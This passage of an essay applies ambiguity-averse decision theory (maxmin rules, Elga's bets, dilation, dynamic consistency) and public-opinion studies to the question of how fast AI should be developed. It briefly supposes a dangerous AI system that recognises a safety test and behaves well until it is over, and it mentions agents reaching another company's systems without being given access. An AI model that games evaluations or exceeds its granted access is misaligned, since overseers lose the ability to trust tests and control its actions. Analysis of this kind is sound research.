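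Barnett is right that ignorance alone doesn't favour delay, but his two possibilities are not symmetric for people alive today. If AI has bad values, it might kill them all, whereas if it has excellent values, a delay means they benefit later. In the pace example, those stakes are 800 points and 20 points respectively. Also, nobody can support a figure like his 15% well, and setting aside the speculative effects in favour of the concrete ones ignores relevant considerations.

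The economist Truman Bewley gave the default a formal role in 1986. In his theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in her range. If each option does better under some of the probabilities, she has no preference between them, so her preferences are incomplete. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability.

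If *p* ranges from 0.1% to 20% and there is no separate disaster, some values of *p* favor developing AI faster and others favor developing it more slowly. Her choice then depends on what she regards as the status quo.

Suppose it is the present pace, which is fast. Going slow is better than going fast only if *p* is above 2.4%. Stopping, which is worth 55 points for certain, is better than going fast only if *p* is above 4.1%. Her range includes values of *p* below both thresholds, so she keeps going fast.

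If the status quo is instead the present *level* of AI, keeping to it means stopping development. Going fast is better than stopping only if *p* is below 4.1%, and going slow is better than stopping only if *p* is below 8.9%. Her range includes values above 8.9%, so she stops. Her evidence, values and rule are the same as before, but they now lead to the opposite policy.

Both readings are natural. A company that plans to train its next model on schedule sees a pause as the change, while a citizen who has just got used to today's chatbots sees a much more capable system as the change. The law usually favours the company, because people may do whatever no law forbids. Those who want a pause therefore have to persuade a legislature, but that doesn't show which pace is safer.

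The choice of status quo doesn't matter when the same option is best at every probability in the range. If *p* were between 5% and 8%, going slow would beat both going fast and stopping throughout, and Bewley's rule would favour it from either starting point. With wider ranges, the rule mostly favours whatever people already consider normal, so it can explain why they are reluctant to change course but can't justify the course they are on.

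### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the odds are unknown and still oppose restricting development. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

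Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous. These include research on risks, early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition and the open release of AI models, so that defenders have good tools and society doesn't depend on a few companies. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and suggest that governments proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

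They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model can affect everything that depends on it, and a single leak can defeat the whole policy. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. A government would need ever stricter controls on research and publication to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer.

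Narayanan and Kapoor's measures avoid much of the paralysis objection, because few of them create grave dangers of their own. Those that are worthwhile at every probability would also pass Bewley's test from any status quo. But fewer measures meet that standard than their term "no regret" suggests. For example, preparing to shut down an escaped system isn't worthwhile if *p* is only 0.1%.

Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. Hospitals can recover from a cyberattack, and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. In the pace example, going fast loses an extra 800 points if AI is dangerous. With a *p* of up to 20% and no separate disaster, better preparation would have to cut that extra loss to 80 before maxmin expected utility favoured the fast pace.

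Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control by far the most speculative danger they discuss. They expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor tasks long before anyone gives it access to important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits this expectation, because the agents reached another company's systems without anyone giving them access.

Governments have also invested little in resilience so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. They attribute this to the number of agencies, legislators and companies that would have to work together. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks in the meantime. They even see some value in testing new models before release, because it could give defenders more time to prepare. That is a reason to delay the release of a dangerous model by weeks or months, even if nobody knows the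 probability of a catastrophe.

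## Can an ambiguity-averse person be exploited?

Humanity may get only one chance with advanced AI, but a government will decide the pace of AI development in stages and learn along the way. Critics of ambiguity aversion argue that series of choices like this expose its flaws. Over several choices, a person who dislikes unknown odds can pass up money she was certain to win, or pay to avoid learning something.

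### Two bets that guarantee $5

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on the same claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person knows she will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. If she takes both, she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other, so she is certain to gain $5.

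Someone with a single probability for rain never refuses both bets. Bet A is worth taking if her probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose her range for rain is 10% to 80% and she follows maxmin expected utility. Bet A's lowest expected value is −$5, at 80%, and Bet B's is −$7.50, at 10%. If she judges each bet by itself, she refuses both and gives up the sure $5 she would gain by taking them together.

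This failing is milder than the one shown by a Dutch book, the standard demonstration that someone's probabilities are irrational. The victim of a Dutch book accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and a bookmaker can repeat the trick until she has nothing left. Someone who refuses both of Elga's bets loses no money, however often he offers them. Still, she cares about money and could see in advance that taking both bets was better than refusing both.

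Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for every claim. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted the consequence Elga finds absurd. Levi thought a person may refuse Bet A based on one reasonable probability and Bet B based on another. Elga admits he has no further argument against this, and only asks his readers to picture someone refusing both bets.

Elga argues against several ways of avoiding the problem. One is to say that refusing Bet A should narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then accepts Bet B. He replies that, by the same reasoning, somebody who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Another is to say that when she refuses Bet A, she should plan to accept Bet B and then keep to the plan. Elga replies that Bet B offers her the same money whether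 or not she refused Bet A, so if she cares only about money, he sees no reason for a rule against breaking plans.

The most successful reply is that someone who follows maxmin expected utility and looks ahead won't refuse both bets. If she has taken Bet A, adding Bet B replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5, so she will add it. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too. Her decision about Bet A is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, and she takes the $5. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his argument doesn't work against this rule.

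Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that this reply assumes people can predict their own choices. Someone with only a vague idea of the chance of rain might pay 50 cents at ten o'clock for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and refuse the same ticket five minutes later. She would be deciding on a whim, so she couldn't know when she took Bet A that she would take Bet B. Most people are probably like this, but the objection is less of a problem for someone who has adopted a definite rule and knows she will follow it, as a government could.

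### How $3 can change a later bet

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the preference for known odds is a misapplied rule of thumb. They give examples that are harder to answer because the person learns something between her choices. They use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The table gives the chance of winning and the lowest expected winnings for each of four $10 bets.

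| Bet wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

A follower of maxmin expected utility would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses her preference, which the sure-thing principle forbids.

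Al-Najjar and Weinstein then spread the bet over two stages. She first decides whether to pay $3. If she pays, she will get $10 if the ball is yellow, and if she doesn't, a yellow ball will bring her nothing. Somebody draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she chooses between black and red, and wins $10 if she is right. At the start, her four possible plans have these lowest expected values:

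| | Bet on black if not yellow | Bet on red if not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3 | $0.33 | $3.67 |
| Don't pay | $3.33 | $0 |

Her best plan is to pay and then bet on red, but if she hadn't paid, she would have done better to bet on black. By the time she bets, she knows the ball isn't yellow, the $3 is gone, and a correct bet wins $10 whether or not she paid. So her bet depends on money she can't get back, which economists teach their students to ignore.

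Siniscalchi points out in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the $3 doesn't cause the difference in bets. Even if the payment were zero, someone who had chosen the yellow prize would still bet on red, and someone without it would still bet on black. The price only determines which plan is best at the start. This makes the example sound less foolish, but her bet still depends on a prize she can no longer win.

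### When learning widens the range

After paying, she bets on red only if she keeps to her plan. Suppose she instead reconsiders when she hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn holds no red balls, the ball must be black. If it holds 80 red balls, the chance of black is 40 in 120, or 1/3. So the chance of black, which was exactly 1/3 before she heard anything, could now be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of red could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black is worth at least $3.33 and a bet on red may be worth nothing, so she now wants to bet on black.

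Her plan already allowed for learning that the ball wasn't yellow, but when she learns this, she wants to abandon the plan. This dynamic inconsistency comes from dilation, in which learning a fact widens a person's range of probabilities.

Her range of probabilities can even widen no matter what she learns. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn of red and black balls, and hides both results. The chance of heads is 1/2. He then tells her only whether the results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. The chance of heads now equals the share of red balls in the urn if they match, and the share of black balls if they don't. Either share could be anything from 0 to 1, so both answers leave her with no idea how likely heads is, and she could have predicted this before hearing the answer.

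Someone with a single probability can't predict a change of this kind. Her probability may rise or fall when she gets the answer, but the possible new values always average out to the old one.

### Paying for nothing, or paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a person subject to such reversals faces a dilemma. Suppose first that she doesn't foresee them. She can have the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or she can pay 10 cents for an arrangement that gives her $10 if the ball is yellow and otherwise lets her bet on black or red after hearing that it isn't. She plans to bet on red, which would make the arrangement worth $6.57 at worst, so she pays. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on black instead. She has then paid 10 cents for the bet on "black or yellow" that she could have had for free, so she is 10 cents worse off whatever colour the ball is.

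Here someone can exploit her. He collects 10 cents for nothing, and can do it again tomorrow if she doesn't learn.

Now suppose that she does foresee the reversal. She can bet on "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" immediately, or first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, she wins $10 either way. If she bets immediately, she chooses "red or yellow", worth $6.67. If she finds out first, she knows that she will switch to black if the ball isn't yellow. That leaves her with "black or yellow", which could be worth as little as $3.33. So she refuses the information although it is free, and she would pay up to $3.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statician who chose not to look at all the data should be embarrassed. Refusing information is especially strange for somebody who dislikes not knowing the odds.

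### Refusing information as the price of commitment

Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational not to foresee the reversal, but he defends the person who foresees it and refuses to learn. He argues that choosing to learn gives her information but also leaves the bet to her later self, who will see things differently. If she could find out the colour and also bind herself to bet on red, learning would do her no harm. In a variant where the information is useful, he shows that it would be worth $3.33 to her if she could bind herself and nothing if she couldn't. She therefore refuses to learn in order to keep control over her later choice, not because she is averse to information as such.

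The three things in Siniscalchi's title are complete freedom in how people may feel about ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people still want to carry out later. A theory can't have all three, because the last two together amount to the sure-thing principle, which anyone who prefers known odds in the urn has to reject. Siniscalchi gives up the assumption that people will want to carry out their plans.

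Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared the ambiguity-averse person with a smoker who flushes his cigarettes so that he won't smoke them later. They thought the smoker's behaviour made sense because he can't reason his craving away, whereas she could change how she thinks about uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that she has already reconsidered her preferences and kept them, so the critics are only expressing a preference of their own. This is a good defence against the charge that she is confused, but she still has to pay people not to tell her things, which a person with a single probability never has to do in choices like these.

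The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff prefer to keep the plan. Under their approach, the person who paid in the $3 example discards every possibility of fewer than 20 red balls when she hears that the ball isn't yellow. Red is then just as good as black, so she can carry on with her plan. If she hadn't paid, she would have kept those possibilities. This means giving up the idea that her choice should depend only on what can still happen. She can also draw different conclusions about an urn from the same news, depending on what she had hoped to win. Siniscalchi is as uncomfortable with this as the critics are.

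### Restricting the set of priors

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition on the set of priors that prevents reversals. In the urn, the chance of black can be calculated in two stages, by multiplying the chance that the ball isn't yellow by the chance that a non-yellow ball is black. Their condition requires the set to include every pairing of a reasonable figure for one with a reasonable figure for the other.

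In this urn both figures run from 1/3 to 1, so to meet the condition her set of priors would have to include a 1/9 chance of black (1/3 × 1/3). She knows that the chance of black is 1/3, so her set fails the condition and the theory doesn't cover her. If she enlarged the set until it met the condition, she would prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" from the start, and her preference would not reverse. But she would also no longer treat the odds of "red or yellow" as known, which is what made that bet attractive.

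Epstein and Schneider thus restrict what people may believe. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that learning that a ball isn't yellow is not unusual, and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't ignore a situation because it causes trouble for the theory.

Hill gives a better reason for the condition in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2020). He argues that a plan covers only the news that a person thinks she might receive. His example is an investor in a company testing a new drug. The drug may turn out good, regular or bad, and she knows only that the chance of "regular" is 1/3. Critics compare her preferences now with her preferences after the company announces that the drug isn't bad. But she may think that the company could also publish its full results or say nothing. She has to take all these possibilities into account now, so her present preference needn't match what she would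 prefer after one of the announcements.

Hill shows that if an ambiguity-averse person knows exactly what she will be told, consistency requires her beliefs to meet Epstein and Schneider's condition. So her range may change as soon as she agrees to receive some information, before she hears any of it. Similarly, an owner deciding whether to insure a house should consider how likely damage would be with the insurance, since people take less care of an insured house. Hill also proves that an ambiguity-averse person who is consistent in this way refuses information only when accepting it would mean losing other information she expected. The investor might decline a report on whether the drug is bad if accepting it meant not learning whether the drug was regular.

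This works well for an investor whose expectations are vague, but it is less convincing for the urn. The urn's contents don't change when she agrees to hear whether the drawn ball is yellow, yet to be consistent she has to give up one of two beliefs that were well founded a moment earlier: that the chance of black is exactly 1/3, or that the split between red and yellow is unknown. Hill keeps her consistent by dropping the idea that her beliefs about the urn are independent of her decision to learn about it.

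### Why changing one's mind may be reasonable

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that she has a good reason to change her mind. She liked "red or yellow" because it gave her a known chance of 2/3. Once yellow is ruled out, a bet on red has an unknown chance between 0 and 2/3, so the plan no longer offers what she valued about it. In their view, sticking to the plan would mean ignoring a change in what she knows about her chances.

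They also expect her to anticipate this. She should treat a bet on red made after the news as a different option from a bet on "red or yellow" made now, even though the two pay the same on every ball. She therefore gives up reduction, the principle that a plan in stages is worth as much as a single bet with the same payoffs.

This reply fits the motive for ambiguity aversion better than the others, because it starts from the person's reason for disliking unknown odds. But it implies that the order in which she learns and chooses can matter as much to her as what she could win. Anyone who controls that order therefore has some power over her, and can get her to pay a few dollars more for the single bet than for the plan in stages.

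### A safety test that changes the plan

A government could face the same problem with AI. Suppose it follows maxmin expected utility, accepts the payoffs in the pace example, and has good evidence that *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, is exactly 2%. It therefore plans to go fast.

Researchers offer it a free safety test, in which they give an AI system an opportunity to misbehave. A safe system behaves well in the test half the time, and otherwise makes some clumsy mistake that looks like misbehaviour. Nobody knows how a dangerous system would behave. It might take the opportunity, or it might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Let *c* be the chance that a dangerous system behaves well, which could be anything from 10% to 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after good behaviour is

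0.02*c* / (0.02*c* + 0.98 × 0.5)

This is about 0.4% if *c* is 10% and about 3.5% if *c* is 90%. After bad behaviour, 1 − *c* replaces *c* in the formula, so the range is again 0.4% to 3.5%.

| | Range for *p* | Fast, at worst | Slow, at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 78 | 74.4 | Fast |
| After good behaviour | 0.4% to 3.5% | 61.0 | 70.1 | Slow |
| After bad behaviour | 0.4% to 3.5% | 61.0 | 70.1 | Slow |

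The test will make the government abandon its plan whatever the result. If the government doesn't foresee this, any money it spends on the test is wasted, because it then goes slow, which it could have done without the test. If it does foresee this, it refuses the test, and by its present estimate it should be willing to give up as much as 3.6 points to avoid it. Someone who wanted AI slowed could exploit this by persuading the government to run a test that nobody knows how to interpret, and a company that wanted speed would have a reason to prevent such a test.

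The reversal depends on the government looking only at the worst case. If it instead used the smooth model, with equal weight on a *c* of 10% and a *c* of 90% and the strong ambiguity aversion of 0.02, it would still go fast after either result, by 75.1 to 74.2. A government with a single estimate of 50% for *c* would learn nothing from the test and would leave *p* at 2%.

The reversal also requires the odds to be well known at the start, and for AI they aren't. If *p* could already be anything from 0.1% to 20%, a government following maxmin expected utility would plan to go slow, and it would still go slow after either result. Dynamic inconsistency is therefore a weaker objection to slowing AI now than to ambiguity aversion in general. It would matter more if researchers someday established that the danger was low and a confusing new result then made them doubt it.

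### Would binding rules help?

A law could require the government to go fast whatever the test found. The government could then run the test without departing from its plan, and would keep the 78 points it expected at the start. In this narrow sense, a binding rule solves the problem, as we would expect from Siniscalchi's argument about commitment.

But the law would commit the government to ignoring the test. Later officials would see a possible 3.5% chance of danger and think the fast pace 9 points worse than the slow one in the worst case. They might well not be the people who passed the law, and a legislature can usually repeal an earlier one's laws. If it couldn't, the country also couldn't react to a danger nobody had foreseen when the law was written. The rule makes the later decision match the earlier one without showing that the earlier one was right.

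The government could also apply Epstein and Schneider's condition and treat *p* as anywhere from 0.4% to 3.5% before the test. It would then go slow from the start and never change its mind. But this would mean ignoring good evidence that *p* is 2%, only because a later test might make *p* less clear.

A better solution is to find out what the test's results would mean before running it. Suppose researchers can show, perhaps by studying systems they have deliberately made dangerous, that a dangerous system would behave well at most 30% of the time. Then *p* would be between 0.4% and 1.2% after good behaviour, and between 2.8% and 3.5% after bad. The government could plan to go fast after good behaviour and slow after bad. That plan is worth at least 79.4, more than going fast without a test, and the government would still want to follow it after seeing the result. It therefore wouldn't need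 a binding rule to stop its own ambiguity aversion from changing the plan, though such a rule might still protect the plan from lobbying.

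## Do people want slower AI because the odds are unknown?

Decision theorists have argued over whether it is reasonable to dislike unknown odds. Their arguments support the public's wish for slower AI only if that dislike is one of the reasons for it. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, but that answer doesn't show whether they would feel differently if they knew the odds. This section starts with the decades of experiments by psychologists and economists on how people react to unknown odds in general.

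### How common the dislike is

*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveyed 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns. On average, about 57% of participants preferred known odds, but the share ranged from 8% to 93%. The average was 51% in the studies that checked whether people strictly preferred known odds or were just breaking a tie.

Some participants may have suspected the experimenter of filling the urn to cheat them, which would fit Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people are wary of rigged odds. Oechssler and Roomets made such cheating impossible by asking students to hammer nails into a board before they knew what it was for. The board became the back of a machine in which rubber balls bounced off the nails into black or white bags, and the number in each bag determined the mix of colours in the urn. Not even the experimenters could know the odds. About 40%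 of the students still avoided the unknown colours, roughly the same share as in a comparison group without the machine. So people can dislike unknown odds without suspecting a cheat, though a habit of suspicion could persist even where nobody can cheat.

*Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) has the best figures for ordinary Americans. A representative panel of 2,991 people could win $15 by drawing a purple ball from one of two boxes. One box held 50 purple and 50 orange balls, and the other held an unknown mix. The known box was chosen by 52%, and the unknown one by 38%, while 10% had no preference. The preference for the known box was also weak, since the median person thought the unknown box was as good as a known 47% chance of winning.

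### Gains, losses and long shots

These bets all offered a fair chance of winning something, but an AI catastrophe would be a loss, and many people think it unlikely. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experiments, and later researchers have drawn a pattern from that literature in which both differences matter. People tend to avoid unknown odds when they have a fair chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to prefer unknown odds when they have a small chance of a gain or a fair chance of a loss.

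Dimmock and colleagues offer a reason for the change at low probabilities. If only one colour in ten wins, the unknown box might hold 90 more winning balls than expected but at most 10 fewer, so there is more to hope for than to fear. In their survey, 60% preferred the unknown box for that bet. With a small chance of a *loss*, the same reasoning should make people wary, because the odds could be much worse than expected but only slightly better.

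In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested the pattern on 501 people in seven groups, giving each group a different bet. Every participant received €20 and chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mix and one with a mix that nobody in the room knew. The researchers then measured how strong each preference was by having participants compare the unknown bag with nine bags with different known odds.

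| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Chose it, leaving out neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |
| 50% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 34% | 38% |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 57% |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% | 85% |

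In the second task, between 63% and 82% of each group gave answers consistent with complete indifference between known and unknown odds. If these people are excluded, the first four rows match the pattern in the earlier literature. But the last column is then based on only 13 to 26 people per row, and its result for an unlikely loss is in the opposite direction from the whole group's. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), also reports that people were mostly neutral or drawn to unknown odds when the bets involved losses or low probabilities.

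A much larger study gives more support to the idea that people dislike unknown odds of an unlikely loss. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) asked 2,939 students in 30 countries how much various bets were worth to them. On average, the students disliked unknown odds of winning about as much as they would dislike an 8-percentage-point drop in their chance of winning. For losses, the average was only about 3 points, but the dislike was strongest when the loss was unlikely. On the fitted line, it was about 7 points for a one-in-eight chance of losing and zero for a seven-in-eight chance.

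These students valued the known and unknown urns in separate parts of the experiment. People react more strongly to unknown odds when they can compare them directly with known ones, as l'Haridon and colleagues note. A person answering a poll about AI has no catastrophe with known odds for comparison, so her dislike of unknown odds may be weaker than it would be if she were comparing two urns.

### What kind of bet is AI?

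People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is an unlikely loss. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average 26%, but the most common was about 1%. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered verbal answers, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction by AI "not at all likely". Since answers differed so much between the two formats, many people probably don't have a settled probability in mind.

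If most people do think extinction is unlikely, the experiments suggest that unknown odds make them somewhat more worried about it. The experiments also suggest that somebody who puts the chance near one half might take slight comfort in unknown odds, because she can hope the true figure is lower.

In the pace example, going fast probably brings a gain and may bring a much larger loss, so choosing the pace of AI isn't a bet on a pure loss either. The closest of Kocher and colleagues' bets has a 10% chance of losing €10 and otherwise wins €10, and the results for it conflict. When participants chose between a bag with known odds and one with unknown odds, 58% took the unknown one. In the second task, they were averse to the unknown bag on average, and the median participant treated its chance of losing as equivalent to a known 12%.

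A rise from 10% to 12% is small. If people inflate lower probabilities in the same proportion, someone whose best estimate of *p* is 2% would act as though it were 2.4%. That is roughly the threshold for going slow, so anyone with an estimate below 2% would still go fast. If people add two percentage points instead, everyone with an estimate above about 0.4% would go slow. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody knows whether an attitude to losing €10 carries over to the risk of extinction.

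If we take the answers people gave Rethink Priorities at face value and accept the example's payoffs, more than half of Americans put *p* well above the threshold and would go slow even without ambiguity aversion. Unknown odds could matter more to the large group who answered about 1%.

If ambiguity aversion lies behind the polls, the people who dislike unknown odds should also be the people who worry about AI. Women worry about AI more than men do in Minderoo's Australian survey and others, but Dimmock and colleagues found more ambiguity aversion among *men* and among people with a college education. Among the students in l'Haridon and colleagues' study, women were more ambiguity averse than men for gains, and the sexes did not differ for losses. The match is therefore poor, but ambiguity aversion is also measured poorly. In the American panel, 42% of respondents contradicted at least one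 of their earlier choices when the researchers checked. Personal characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences between individual students. Trautmann and van de Kuilen also report mixed results on whether ambiguity attitudes measured in the laboratory predict behaviour outside it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists who study hazards, rather than bets, have found other features that alarm people. Paul Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on various scales. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" combined a lack of control with the potential for fatal catastrophes, and "unknown risk" combined novelty with effects that people can't observe or that appear only later. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly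 laypeople wanted it regulated, while its score for unknown risk mattered much less.

If AI resembles the hazards Slovic studied, fear of an uncontrollable catastrophe explains the wish for caution better than unfamiliarity does. Researchers can now place AI on his two dimensions using the Basel Risk Norms, which *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced in 2024. The norms rate 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales that include dread, newness and how well known the risk is.

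But even a very high score for unfamiliarity wouldn't show that people dislike unknown odds. A new vaccine can be unfamiliar to patients even though a large trial has measured how often it causes side effects. War is familiar, but nobody can give reliable odds of one breaking out next year. Psychologists' "unknown risk" and economists' "ambiguity" both apply to AI, so they are easy to confuse.

The two dimensions also don't appear in every study. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that Americans' ratings of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them did not always divide into dread and the unknown. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, 973 people rated consumer products, and three dimensions fitted their answers: benefits, dread and individual responsibility. Familiarity was grouped with benefits, so people seemed to see familiar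 products mainly as useful. Across these studies, dread has appeared more consistently than the unknown.

### A high estimate of the danger

The simplest rival explanation is that people want slower AI because they think AI is dangerous. A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some evidence of how people's estimates of the risk and their confidence change together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of the audience at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

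Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

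People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them. Someone worried mainly because she didn't know the odds should feel some relief as she becomes surer of them, unless her estimate rises enough to outweigh it. The results are therefore easier to explain by a fear of high odds than by a dislike of unknown ones. But the survey is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey also didn't ask whether people wanted AI slowed.

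A high estimate can also result from disliking AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) describes a pattern that researchers have found with many technologies, including nuclear energy and genetically modified food. People who consider a technology useful tend to see it as safe, and those who consider it risky tend to see few benefits in it. Someone who resents AI because it threatens her job may therefore give a high probability of extinction without having thought much about how it would happen.

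### Jobs, children and distrust

Many people have more immediate worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last on average, though it did slightly better among people under 25.

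Of the six themes, extinction probably has the least certain odds, so the result is some evidence that unknown odds do little to motivate people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers work in advocacy and communications and were looking for messages that would mobilise the public.

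The test ranked messages against one another, so it did not measure whether any of them raised people's concern about AI or their support for slowing it. A respondent could be terrified of extinction and still think that a petition about jobs was more likely to succeed. Each theme's average also depends on just three messages. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's score rose to the middle of the scale.

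Distrust of AI companies could cause both kinds of worry. In the five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) also identifies trust as one of the main influences on how risky people consider AI. Someone who doesn't mind unknown odds may still think AI is more dangerous because she distrusts the companies, or may object to their power however safe their systems are. Someone who also distrusts the government may want AI slowed but oppose giving officials the authority to slow it, and a single question about the pace of AI wouldn't reveal this.

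### Losses and the status quo

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, can produce much the same caution as ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone counts every loss in the pace example double, so that the bad outcomes become −2,000 for going fast and −400 for going slow. Her threshold for going slow falls from 2.4% to about 1.2%. If she learned that *p* was exactly 2%, she would still go slow, while a person who disliked only the ambiguity would now go fast.

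Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, found no difference in people's loss aversion between known and unknown odds. Loss aversion is therefore separable from ambiguity aversion, and people can be loss averse even when they know the odds. It is a plausible reason for wanting slower AI for anyone who already has a job and a way of life she likes and thinks of AI's benefits as extras.

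Attachment to the status quo explains the polls less easily. People attached to the present *pace* of AI should call it "about right", but most of AP-NORC's respondents didn't. Those respondents would have to be attached to the present state of the world instead, and see fast development as a threat to it. A survey could test this by asking people about giving up AI tools they already use. If they opposed losing those tools as firmly as they opposed faster development of new ones, they would mostly be objecting to change.

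### An experiment to separate the motives

Experiments that change how AI's risks are described don't necessarily change how precisely people know the odds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that warnings about extinction don't distract people from the harm AI is already doing. According to DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, their three experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who were more concerned about immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination than about extinction. These results help rank people's worries, but a vivid warning can make a disaster seem more likely as well as making its odds seem less certain.

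To isolate the effect of unknown odds, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. They could describe a fast and a slow policy to a large sample, with the same benefits and drawbacks each time, and randomly vary only what they say about the chance of catastrophe:

| Group | Chance if AI goes fast | Chance if AI goes slow | Effect of disliking unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly 2% | Exactly 1% | (baseline) |
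| B | Between 0 and 4% | Exactly 1% | More support for slowing |
| C | Exactly 2% | Between 0 and 2% | Less support for slowing |

People who want slower AI because of jobs or distrust should answer similarly in all three groups. Group C is the most informative. A general dislike of AI could make people read the range in group B pessimistically, but it would give them no reason to support a *faster* pace when the odds of the slow one became vague. The researchers should also ask everyone afterwards for a best estimate of both chances, because people in group B might read "between 0 and 4%" as a polite way of saying 4%. Their extra caution would then come from a higher estimate rather than from ambiguity aversion.

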